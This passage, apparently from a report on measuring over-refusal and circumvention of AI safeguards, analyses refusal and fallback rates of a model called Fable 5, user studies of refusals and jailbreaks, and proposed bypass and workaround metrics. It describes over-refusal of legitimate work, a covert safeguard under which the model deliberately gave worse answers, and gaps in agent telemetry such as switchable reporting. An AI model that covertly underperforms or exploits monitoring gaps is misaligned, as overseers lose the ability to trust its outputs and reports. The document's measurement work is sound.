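The overall rate was 36%, but it depends on which subjects were tested. A test with only mathematics, philosophy and econometrics would have given 0%, and one with only school biology 100%. The tester also concluded that the classifier blocked school biology more than virology. The evidence for this is weak. The classifier blocked all 15 school biology questions and 11 of the 15 virology questions, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if it were equally likely to block both subjects. The evidence that it blocked most school biology is much stronger. If the 15 questions were typical, the true rate was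 probably above 78%.

Results like these can go out of date within days. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" caused a downgrade on the Wednesday after launch but got a normal answer later that week. A single exam question is also much simpler than real work. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a document that Hanne attaches can cause a block even if her own message is harmless.

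### When testers count refusals as failures

Organisations that test AI models' abilities also ended up measuring over-refusal, because Fable 5's safeguards interrupted their tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions instead. Testers who used the API, which connects other software directly to the model, got a refusal unless they turned on this fallback. They had to decide whether to count a refusal as a wrong answer.

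Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and still achieved the highest score recorded at the time, 53%. It refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks. The company Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions: 93.18% (second place) when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% (94th place) when every refusal counted as a failure.

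These two scores also put limits on the refusal rate. If the answers were otherwise the same, Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions, because the whole difference between the scores comes from questions that it refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because it answered the other 55.6% correctly. The 93.18% score is more realistic for a user whose app switches to Opus 4.8 automatically, while the 55.56% score fits a business that uses the API without a fallback.

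The same change in scoring lowered the result on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Most of the index covers work that the classifiers don't affect, so the average barely changed even though the classifiers made the model unreliable for scientists.

Comparing one model under two sets of safeguards gives a more direct estimate of how much they lower performance. Kelly, in a blog post for the vendor Waxell, compared scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with looser safeguards for approved users, scored 60.9%. Some of the gap may be chance, and it doesn't measure how often requests are refused, because a model can recover from a block or fail for other reasons.

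### Real traffic and the 5% of sessions

Only the provider can measure over-refusal across all its users' requests. It can have reviewers judge which requests in a random sample of blocked ones were harmless, then use that share to estimate the number of harmless requests among all blocks. Harmful requests are rare, so dividing this number by all requests instead of only the harmless ones barely changes the rate. Reviewers need to see the requests, which can deter some users. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning test on Fable 5 under that policy.

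Reviewers can't see users' intent and may disagree about which requests are harmless, so the provider should report how often reviewers agree, as hospital researchers do for drug alerts.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it reported that the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct fallbacks, and it is a share of sessions, not requests. Even at a low rate per session, fallbacks could be a common experience for regular users. If the rate were exactly 5% and sessions were independent, a user with 20 sessions would have a 64% chance of at least one fallback (1 − 0.95^20). At 3%, the chance would be 46%.

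Session length also affects the share of sessions with at least one flag. If the classifier flags each request with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag in a session of *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 0.5%, that is 4.9% for a session of 10 requests and 39% for a session of 100. If users moved from short chats to long agent sessions, this share would rise steeply even if the classifier didn't change.

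A count of flagged requests has the opposite weakness, because one flag can affect many answers. After an automatic switch in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the fallback model until the user changes it back. Suppose the classifier flags only the 6th of Hanne's 30 requests in a conversation. That is 3.3% of her requests, but if she doesn't switch back, the weaker model answers 25 of them, or 83%. If she does switch back, the original request is still in the conversation and may cause another fallback, so the log could show several flags for one question. A provider should report the share of requests flagged, the share of sessions with a flag, and the share of answers that came from the fallback model.

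### Why averages hide specialists

The 64% figure is based on all users running the same risk, which can't be true when the classifiers cover only a few subjects. Suppose 1,000 users have 20 sessions each, and 50 of them are biologists or security specialists who get a fallback in 80% of their sessions. If the overall rate is still 5%, everyone else gets one in about 1% of sessions.

| Group | Users | Sessions with a fallback | Chance of at least one in 20 sessions |
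|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 50 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 1% | 19% |
| All users | 1,000 | 5% | 23% |

Fewer people encounter a fallback than the simple calculation implies, but the specialists encounter 16 each. The specialists also have the most reason to look for another tool.

A safeguard's effects can be concentrated in very few organisations. Anthropic estimated that another safeguard, on requests about building advanced AI models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent as much traffic as others, the safeguard would affect 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of all traffic, it would affect 3%.

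The overall refusal rate can fall because specialists give up. Suppose 100 biologists and 900 other users send 100 requests each, and the classifier blocks 20% of the biologists' requests and 0.5% of the others'. The overall rate is 2.45%. If half the biologists leave, it falls to 1.53%, although the classifier blocks the remaining users just as often. The rate also falls if the biologists stay but stop asking about biology. A provider can guard against this by following a fixed group of users from one month to the next, counting those who left, and publishing rates by subject.

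### Fable's safeguards from June to November 2026

The safeguard for AI development was also unusual because users couldn't see it. Fable 5 deliberately gave worse answers to these requests instead of refusing them or handing them over. The system card, the long safety document published with the model, disclosed this, and researchers and developers protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the day after launch that Anthropic had apologised and made the safeguard visible.

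Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Willison reproduced that explanation along with the apology. The argument may be correct, but outsiders couldn't have checked it, because a tester who received a deliberately weakened answer would have recorded a poor answer, not a refusal.

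The visible safeguards became stricter before Anthropic loosened them. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on the model after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

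In August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for what to block, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly for everyday questions about health and education. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

An 85% cut in total fallbacks can leave some users with as many as before. Suppose that of 1,000 biology fallbacks, 870 came from everyday questions and 130 from professional research. If the new classifier removed 850 of the everyday ones, 150 would remain, including all 130 of the researchers'. A reported cut in fallbacks should also come with the share of harmful requests that the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives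 no miss rate.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The article doesn't give the baseline for the 85%, but Anthropic compared Fable 5.1's false positives with those of Fable 5 at launch, which is evidence that the baseline was the June launch. In that case, the 85% is probably the August improvement reported again, and 15 of every 100 original fallbacks remain. If the baseline was the August classifier, only about 2 remain. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to intervene than those of Opus 5.

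The current model, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9 and keeps strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Users who do routine cybersecurity work "should expect high fallback rates", according to the help page for all three Fable models, which gives no figure. The 5% from June is for a different model with different classifiers, so it is not a measure of the current rate.

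### Complaints and appeals

Complaints are the easiest evidence of over-refusal to collect, and often the most specific. The software engineer Osmani listed harmless requests that Fable 5 had handed to Opus, including a statistics calculator for clinical trial data. Developers can test new classifiers on such examples, which is why Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests through a feedback button.

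The number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of over-refusals. People with large audiences or strong opinions complain more, and one post can prompt hundreds of people to report a problem they would otherwise have ignored. Most people who are refused probably say nothing, and some stop using the product. A fall in complaints could mean that the safeguard improved, that users got used to it, or that the most frustrated users left.

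The protest over the hidden safeguard shows that the volume of complaints can be a poor measure of how often a safeguard affects users. It was one of the loudest reactions to Fable 5, yet the safeguard affected only about 0.03% of traffic. The protest began with a paragraph in the system card, since users couldn't have recognised the weakened answers. If Anthropic had not disclosed the safeguard, there might have been no complaints about it.

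When a user formally appeals a block, a reviewer decides whether it was wrong. But the share of appeals that succeed isn't a false positive rate, because people appeal when they expect to win and the answer is worth the wait. If a classifier blocked 5,000 requests and 40 of 50 appeals succeeded, reviewers have established only that at least 40 blocks were wrong.

A short survey after a random sample of blocks would avoid much of this bias. Hanne's employer could ask employees after every tenth fallback what the request was for. A reviewer who knows the employee's job could then judge whether the request was harmless. The employer should also count unanswered surveys, because people who are fed up with the tool may ignore them.

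### How people respond to refusals

How a refusal affects the user depends partly on how often refusals occur. Nahar and colleagues tested this with 599 people in the United States in February 2026. Each participant read 18 questions on subjects such as health and law, together with prepared answers that appeared to come from a live AI system. Some answers were correct and others false. Depending on the group, 0, 2 or 4 of the 18 responses were refusals, with or without a reason. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5 and rated the accuracy of the answers.

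Participants rated the false answers an average of 0.82 points less accurate than the correct ones, yet they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Unexplained refusals scored only about 1.2 out of 5, whether participants saw two or four.

| Refusals among the 18 responses | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

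Giving reasons for refusals helped when refusals were rare, but with four refusals the improvement was small enough to be chance. Even with two explained refusals, average satisfaction across all 18 responses was slightly lower than in the group that saw no refusals (3.21 against 3.38), a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Refusing some questions also didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate to participants.

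These refusals were due to too little or conflicting information, not safety, and the system said it was "unable to answer". A safety refusal also implies that the request might be improper, which could annoy a harmless user more. The participants hadn't chosen the questions, had no work that depended on the answers, and couldn't switch to another chatbot. The experiment therefore measured dissatisfaction, not whether dissatisfied people circumvent a safeguard.

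Three other studies, summarized by Nahar and colleagues, are more directly about safety refusals. Pasch found that users rated ethics-based refusals substantially below ordinary responses. Zheng and colleagues found that people preferred refusals with an explanation to direct ones, but still preferred a full answer to any refusal. Wester and colleagues found that short denials without a justification were the most frustrating. All three results are consistent with the larger experiment, although the summary doesn't include effect sizes.

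A fallback may annoy people less than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer and a notice about the switch. Anthropic calls it "a far better experience" than a refusal. Nahar and colleagues didn't test fallbacks. Repeating their experiment with a third option, a weaker answer labelled as such, would help show whether fallbacks annoy people less.

### The case for accepting some false positives

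A classifier could avoid all false positives by allowing every request. Anthropic's main argument for blocking some harmless requests is that allowing a harmful one can do far more harm. A wrongly blocked user loses time, but help with a biological weapon could contribute to a catastrophe.

Suppose blocking a harmless request costs *c*, answering a harmful one costs *L*, and the chance that a request is harmful is *p*. Blocking is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which for rare harms means when *p* is above roughly *c*/*L*. With invented figures of $10 for the user's lost time and $100 million for the harm, the threshold is a 1 in 10 million chance of harm. If a fallback answer reduces the user's loss to $1, the threshold drops to 1 in 100 million. Under these assumptions, a classifier could be justified even if almost every request it blocks is harmless.

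Anthropic gives two further reasons for blocking broadly. The first is that attackers often find jailbreaks that get them only slightly past a classifier's boundary. If the classifier also blocks a wide margin of harmless requests, those jailbreaks unlock only harmless requests. The second is that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the release of Fable 5 by weeks or months, and people in other fields could not have used the model in the meantime.

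The strength of the case depends on *L*, which should include only the harm that the block prevents. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, the block prevents little. The technique that Amazon's researchers reported is an example. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. By that account, the classifier Anthropic added in response interrupted more routine coding without removing any danger that other models didn't also pose, although it helped end the dispute with the government.

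The rule also leaves out what blocked users do next. If Hanne takes her toxicology request to an unprotected chatbot, the block does more harm than wasting ten minutes of her time. She may do the rest of her work there too, including work that the safeguard would have protected. Counting this harm raises *c*, which raises the threshold for blocking. For specialists who meet a fallback in most sessions, *c* could be much higher than for everyone else. Verified access, which loosens the safeguards for professionals whose identity and work the provider has checked, is one way to treat the two groups differently.

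## Measuring what blocked users do next

A legitimate user can respond to a refusal in several ways, and each leaves a different record. After the classifier flagged Hanne's request for toxicology test records, she took it to a free chatbot, but her employer's dashboard would have looked the same if she had given up.

| What the user does | Record it leaves | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up | A refusal with no further message | The provider, and an employer that keeps chat logs |
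| Explains the purpose | A second message with new context | The same |
| Rewords or resends the request | A second request with the same aim, perhaps in a new conversation | The same, if they can link one user's conversations |
| Uses a jailbreak | A message that tries to get past the refusal | The same |
| Changes model | A request in another provider's log | The second provider, or a service that handles traffic to both models |
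| Installs an open model with its refusals removed | A download, then files on a computer | The download site, then only whoever controls the computer |
| Uses a tool the employer hasn't approved | An account elsewhere and perhaps a website visit | The tool's provider; the employer only if the visit crosses its network or devices |

The rows can overlap. Hanne's free chatbot, for example, was both another model and an unapproved tool. The best evidence covers people who try again in the same conversation, because researchers can read what they wrote.

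### What public chat logs show

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two collections of chatbot conversations to study how refusals by 15 models affected users. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a research website where visitors tried many models between April and August 2023, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models.

People who send risky requests tend to write fewer messages whether or not the model refuses, so directly comparing refused and answered requests would be misleading. Kireyev therefore compared near-identical prompts. Models generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. One request for a cartoon synopsis appeared word for word in ten conversations, and GPT-4 Turbo refused it in nine.

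Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of model and log. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Adjusting for similar prompts made a large difference. For Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, it cut the gap from 21 points to 3, and the remaining gap could have been chance.

An AI judge then classified the messages users sent after a refusal. Of those that contained text, 58% retried or rephrased the refused request and another 20% used jailbreak-style tactics. By comparison, 6.5% of follow-ups to answered requests used such tactics.

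These percentages exclude users who stopped after a refusal. The 13 combinations include 22,242 refused conversations, and users continued only 3,046 of them, or 14%. At most 11% of the refusals therefore led directly to a retry or a jailbreak attempt in the same conversation. The full share of refusals that users retried is probably higher, because some people sent the same prompt again in a new conversation. WildChat records a scrambled version of each user's internet address, which lets researchers link many of these attempts, but LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifier.

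A few persistent people can also greatly affect the results. Among GPT-3.5 users in WildChat, 78% of non-empty follow-ups were retries or jailbreak attempts. Of all follow-ups, 41% contained no text, so a search for reworded requests would have missed them. A provider should therefore report the share of users who try again as well as the share of refusals.

*WildChat* (2024) reports that many jailbreak prompts in the collection it introduced were exact copies of text circulating online. Copying takes little effort or skill, so using a jailbreak isn't good evidence that someone is a determined attacker.

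None of these figures measures jailbreaking for convenience, and they can't be used to estimate how many users had harmless aims. Kireyev included only conversations whose first message had at least a slight risk score from a moderation tool, and did not assess whether users' aims were harmless. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) labelled 2.2 million conversations but deliberately ignored intent. It counted a successful jailbreak whenever software rated both the user's and the model's text as toxic, which happened in 36,288 conversations. That rule could count a novelist's violent scene and might miss a polite request for help with a poisoning.

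### Why people try again

In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). Of the 834 who answered a question about refusals, 351 (42%) said a chatbot had refused a task at least once. Of those 351, 231 said they had tried to get the output anyway.

That is 28% of the 834 people, which the paper reports as the share who jailbreak, and 68% of the 338 who had met a refusal and answered the follow-up question. The 68% is more useful for predicting how people respond to a refusal, because the 28% also depends on how often chatbots refuse. Neither can be compared with the 14% of refused conversations that users continued in Kireyev's logs. Those two percentages count people rather than conversations, so someone who accepted 19 refusals and challenged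 one would still count as having tried.

The survey also defined jailbreaking so broadly that a user who honestly explained the purpose of a request and got an answer would count as having jailbroken the chatbot. Respondents who had tried jailbreaking could choose more than one motive, and just over half chose each of the three offered: entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits, and getting specific information. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong".

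Only wanting specific information clearly suggests that a refusal got in the way of a task. But the survey had no question about what information people wanted, so we can't tell from it how many of them had harmless aims.

Interviews can explain motives in more detail but can't show how common they are. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in varied jobs who deliberately got models to produce adversarial output. These people had set out to test or defeat a model, so their accounts may not apply to an employee who meets one refusal during ordinary work.

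### Why explaining a purpose is repair

Explaining the real purpose of a refused request isn't circumvention. It is legitimate repair, and it should have its own count.

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested how much such explanations help. They took 398 requests that looked harmful, gave each a harmless purpose, and simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. In some conversations, the simulated user explained the purpose. In others, the user only rephrased the request, objected to the response or made neutral remarks. The researchers listed the harmless information each user needed and measured how much of it the model provided.

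The first response provided 11% to 38% of that information, depending on the model. By the end of the conversation, the range was 37% to 75% with an explanation and 15% to 50% without one. GPT-5.4, for example, went from 31% to 65% with an explanation and to 43% without one.

Explanations also increased harmfulness. On a five-point scale where 4 or more means harmful, GPT-5.4's average score rose from 1.4 to 2.7 with an explanation and to 2.1 without. The simulated purposes were always genuine, whereas a real user can invent one. If Hanne says she needs the toxicology records to test laboratory software, that counts as repair, but falsely claiming to be a doctor would be circumvention, even though her aim is harmless.

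Counting users' explanations together with bypass attempts would penalise a provider for improving its product. If a model starts asking users what a request is for, more of them will explain, and the combined count will rise even though the safeguard is working better. The provider should report separately how many users explain their purpose and how many of those then get an answer. Users have little reason to keep explaining if it rarely works.

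Repeatedly trying to fix a failed exchange may also drive people away. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates had sent by January 2024. Revising prompts, expressing frustration and asking for clarification all predicted that a student would stop using ChatGPT. The sample was small, and the difficulties included poor answers as well as refusals, but the result suggests that a user who keeps trying in one conversation may still leave a few weeks later.

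### When a second attempt counts as a workaround

A sequence of messages is a workaround for convenience if it meets four conditions:

- A safeguard refused, blocked or downgraded the request.
- The user made a second attempt with the same aim, without adding genuine context.
- The second attempt got the user substantially what the first had asked for.
- An independent reviewer judged that the aim was harmless.

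The first condition excludes refusals where the assistant simply can't do what was asked. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 programming conversations from WildChat and found an explicit refusal in 31% of them. The rate was 63% where users wanted something other than text, such as an image. A user who rewords such a request is working around a product limit rather than a safeguard.

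To check the second condition, the provider needs to look at all of a user's conversations. A 24-hour window would be a reasonable starting point, although no study supports that exact length. Resending the same words counts if the request then succeeds, because the user has given the safeguard no better information, but asking a different, safer question does not, because the user has accepted the refusal.

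Reviewers should not know whether the second attempt succeeded, since a harmless-looking answer can make the request seem harmless too. They also need an "unclear" category, and the published figures should include the number of cases in it.

### From 1,000 refusals to a workaround rate

Suppose a provider takes a random sample of 1,000 refusals and reviewers follow each one for 24 hours.

| Step | Refusals remaining |
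|---|---|
| A safeguard refused the request | 1,000 |
| The user tried again with the same aim | 400 |
| The user added no genuine context | 280 |
| The second attempt succeeded | 150 |
| The reviewer judged the aim harmless | 90 |

The workaround rate is 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. Of the other 60 successful attempts, reviewers judged 20 harmful and 40 unclear. If all the unclear cases were harmless, the rate would be 13%, so the provider should report a range of 9% to 13%. The 120 users who added genuine context are counted separately as repairs.

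The provider should also have reviewers judge the aims of all 1,000 requests. If 600 were harmless, users bypassed 15% of the refusals of harmless requests. This second rate is more stable because it excludes harmful requests. If attackers sent another 1,000 harmful requests and the safeguard refused them all, the first rate would halve to 4.5%, although legitimate users had not changed their behaviour, while the second would stay at 15%.

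Labelling errors can distort the result. Suppose the provider replaces its reviewers with an AI judge that correctly labels 90% of the true workarounds but wrongly labels 5% of the other sequences as workarounds. It would find 81 of the 90 true cases and add about 46 false ones from the other 910, so the measured rate would be 12.7% instead of 9%. Most of the error comes from the false cases, because the other sequences outnumber the true workarounds by about ten to one.

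If the provider knows both error rates, it can correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

The corrected rate here is (0.127 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 9%. To find the judge's error rates, reviewers need to check a random sample of the sequences it labelled as workarounds and another of those it didn't. They should repeat this whenever the model or the judge changes. If the judge's false positive rate rose from 5% to 8%, the measured rate would rise from 12.7% to 15.4% with no change in what users did.

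Mistaking a useful answer for a refusal is especially damaging, because people often refine a request after a useful answer, and this ordinary refinement then looks like a successful workaround. Kireyev's two AI judges agreed on 89% of first responses overall. But for GPT-4o-mini in ordinary WildChat traffic, the second judge disagreed with 82% of the main refusal labels. There were 978 refusals under the main labels and only 339 under the second judge's. Overall agreement can be high simply because most responses are obviously answers, so a provider should check agreement on the responses labelled as refusals.

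### Users who take the request to another model

In the worked example, 600 of the 1,000 refusals had no visible second attempt. Some of these users gave up, while others may have taken the request to another company's model. The provider's log looks the same in both cases. If 150 of these users got an answer to a harmless request elsewhere, the true workaround rate would be 24% rather than 9%.

Stricter safeguards could lower the published rate without reducing the number of workarounds. If rewording stopped working for 60 of the 90 users and they all went to another provider, the original provider would report a fall from 9% to 3%. Those 60 users would still have worked around the safeguard, and the original provider would have lost any chance to see or limit what they did next.

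Many chatbot users already have another platform to turn to if one refuses a request. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025. Of 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82% used at least two platforms. On the question about frustrations, 26 of 170 responses (15%) mentioned censorship, including refusals of legitimate requests. Among those who rated Grok, xAI's chatbot (also 26 people), its content policy was the strongest reason for choosing it. The researchers recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and through professional networks, so other users may have fewer alternatives. They also did not ask whether people switched platforms immediately after a refusal.

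A routing service, which sends requests to models from many companies, can observe some of these moves. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) describes how one such service, OpenRouter, lets developers name a fallback model to use when their first choice fails under specified conditions. Its logs could show a refusal followed by the same request to another model. The published usage data are less specific. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) on OpenRouter, found that roleplay made up more than half of open-model use. It suggested that lighter content filters were part of the appeal of open models. But the study measured use in tokens rather than users, so very long roleplay conversations can raise that share. The data also don't show how many users had first tried a stricter model.

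A provider could measure departures by asking a random sample of refused users the next day whether they still needed the answer and where they had got it. Some would not reply or would not want to say. A panel of volunteers who shared their logs from every AI tool would give better evidence, although these volunteers may be unusually cautious or open.

### Open models with their refusals removed

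Anyone can download an open model and change it. Some people remove its trained refusals and publish the result, often on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A user who runs such a model on a personal computer leaves no chat log with any provider.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 of these altered models among more than 700,000 on the site. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 copies that others had compressed to run on ordinary computers, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Producers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once a new tool had automated most of the work. The two studies used different periods and definitions, so the difference between 11,598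 and 3,471 doesn't indicate a decline.

These counts measure supply, while downloads are closer to a measure of use. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. The average is a poor guide to a typical model, because the tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten accounted for at least 14% of the total. Downloads can also overstate the number of users, since one person can download many models and automated systems may download the same one repeatedly, or understate it, since a single download can serve a whole office for years.

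10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended altered models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots made up 37% of the applications, and document-processing tools 16%. 10a Labs classified the software, not its users, so these percentages don't show how many users had harmless aims. Neither study shows how many people installed an altered model because another model had refused a legitimate request.

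An employer can at least search its managed computers for model files and the programs that run them. It would then have to ask why each model was there, since an open model may also be a sensible way to keep patient data off the internet.

### Unapproved tools at work

Surveys of employees suggest that unapproved AI use is common, but the figures vary with the question. Microsoft reported that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and that 51% did so every week. MarketingProfs reported that in an August 2025 survey of 1,003 employed US adults by Cybernews, a security news site, 59% said they used tools their employer hadn't approved.

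A survey by the computer maker Lenovo found a lower figure, with between a fifth and a third of employees using AI outside the control of their IT department, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026, all at organisations with at least 1,000 workers. The figure may be lower because large organisations provide more approved tools, or because some employees don't know which tools their IT department controls.

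The highest figure is a percentage of companies, not people. Fortune (2025) described an MIT study in which employees at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. If a tenth of the staff at every company used such tools, the figure could be 100% when counting companies but 10% when counting employees.

The motives in these surveys are more about speed and a lack of suitable tools than about refusals. The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that about 60% would accept security risks from unapproved tools to work faster or meet deadlines, and 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if there was no approved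 option. In the Cybernews survey, 52% said their employer provided approved tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Microsoft, Lenovo and BlackFog all sell products that employers might buy in response to such findings.

None of these percentages is a workaround rate, because they include people whose approved tool never refused them and people who had no approved tool. An employer that wants to know how often refusals drive staff elsewhere should ask employees what they did next the last time the approved assistant refused a work request. The survey should offer every path in the table at the start of this section as an answer, including giving up. It should also be anonymous, because Hanne is unlikely to report her personal chatbot account if her manager will see the answer.

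## Combining the counts into measures that show erosion over time

Session records, seeded tests, reviewed refusals and surveys each show how often people circumvent one kind of safeguard at one time. To find out whether protection is weakening, an employer or provider has to repeat a few measures and calculate them the same way each time. Waiting for an incident is a poor substitute. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that "oversight saturation", in which agents do more than people can review, can set in long before any visible failure.

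### Seven measures

The seven measures below are a proposal, not an established standard, although companies already use some of them.

| Measure | Formula | Data source | How often | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing bypass rate | Actions in bypass mode outside a sealed environment ÷ all actions that would face a check in manual mode | Records of modes and environments | Weekly | Treats harmless and dangerous actions alike |
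| Exempted share | Actions that skip a prompt because of a broad allow rule ÷ all such actions outside bypass mode | Settings files and command logs | Weekly | Logs may not show which rule applied |
| Detection rate | Seeded items stopped ÷ seeded items shown | Seeded tests | Quarterly | Small samples |
| Workaround rate after refusal | Refusals of harmless requests that users get around ÷ all refusals of harmless requests | Reviewed sample of refusals | Quarterly | Misses users who move to another tool |
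| False positive rate | Harmless items blocked ÷ all harmless items | Reviewed sample of traffic | Monthly, and after each classifier update | Reviewers may disagree about what is harmless |
| Time to first bypass | Median days from a user's first session to their first in bypass mode | Mode records, linked by user | Quarterly | Many users may not have bypassed anything yet |
| Time to restoration | Median time from switching a safeguard off to switching it back on | Mode records | Monthly | The median hides a few very long bypasses |

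The bypass rate and the exempted share count actions instead of sessions or users, because one overnight session can contain more actions than several daytime ones.

Airports routinely measure detection rates, and Anthropic measured one in its experiment with paid testers. Anthropic has also published a bypass rate by session and a count of broad rules by user. It reported a 0.4% false positive rate for auto mode's classifier, according to *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of that classifier. Process plants record when each bypass starts and ends, so they can calculate restoration times. The workaround rate and the time to first bypass appear to be new measures, although Kireyev's study of chat logs came close to measuring the workaround rate.

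*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar set of 14 metrics to track how far AI companies have automated their own research and whether people still oversee it. One is the share of sabotage attempts that a company's oversight catches when testers instruct an AI system to make them. Another compares the defects in AI-written work that received different amounts of human review. A third is a list of what AI systems may do without approval, though the paper warns that this list may not match practice if exceptions are easy to get or approval is perfunctory. For the same reason, the seven measures here count people's actions rather than relying on the rules.

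The paper also warns that many of its metrics are lagging indicators, which show a change only after it has happened. This is true of the bypass rate, which rises once people have changed their habits, but less true of the false positive rate, which can rise before those habits change.

The two time measures need extra care because some of the events haven't happened yet. Suppose 20 developers start using an agent, and five use bypass mode within 30 days. On day 30, another five move to other teams without having used it. Of the remaining ten, two use it by day 60. Dividing seven by 20 gives 35%, which treats the five who moved as if they had stayed and not used bypass mode by day 60.

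The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival, counts each person only while they are under observation. In the first 30 days, 15 of 20 developers (75%) avoided bypass mode, and in the next 30 days, 8 of 10 (80%) did. Multiplying these gives 60%, so an estimated 40% of developers would use bypass mode by day 60. The median time to first bypass is the day this estimate reaches 50%, which hasn't happened yet here.

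Restoration times have the same problem, because a safeguard that is still off has no restoration time yet. Leaving out such cases would make restoration look faster than it is. Closing a session in bypass mode should count as a restoration only if the user's next session starts with the safeguard on. The employer should also report the total time without protection. If nine bypasses last a day each and a tenth lasts 90 days, the median is one day, but the tenth accounts for 91% of the total time.

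### What the logs record and leave out

Software can supply most of the data. According to Anthropic's *monitoring usage*, Claude Code can send an employer a record of every permission decision and every change of permission mode. The record includes whether a person or a setting made each decision. Anthropic also logs the source of each decision for its desktop agent, Cowork. Codex logs its approval policy and sandbox mode once, at the start of each session, according to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026).

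These records have gaps that affect the measures. Claude Code logs a mode event only when the mode changes, so the employer also needs to know which mode each session started in. The label "config" covers decisions made by an allow rule, the permission mode or a temporary permission, as well as tools that are always safe, and the record doesn't show which applied. To calculate the exempted share, the employer has to compare each command with the user's saved rules, but Claude Code logs the text of commands only if the employer turns that on.

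Claude Code logs each refusal, so a single turn can produce two records if the fallback model also refuses. An employer that counted both would overstate how often its users encountered a refusal.

Missing data can make a team look safer than it is. Developers can switch off part of Claude Code's reporting unless an administrator locks the setting, and the count misses any bypasses on a machine that sends no records. The employer should therefore publish every rate with the share of active machines that sent data.

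### Effective coverage

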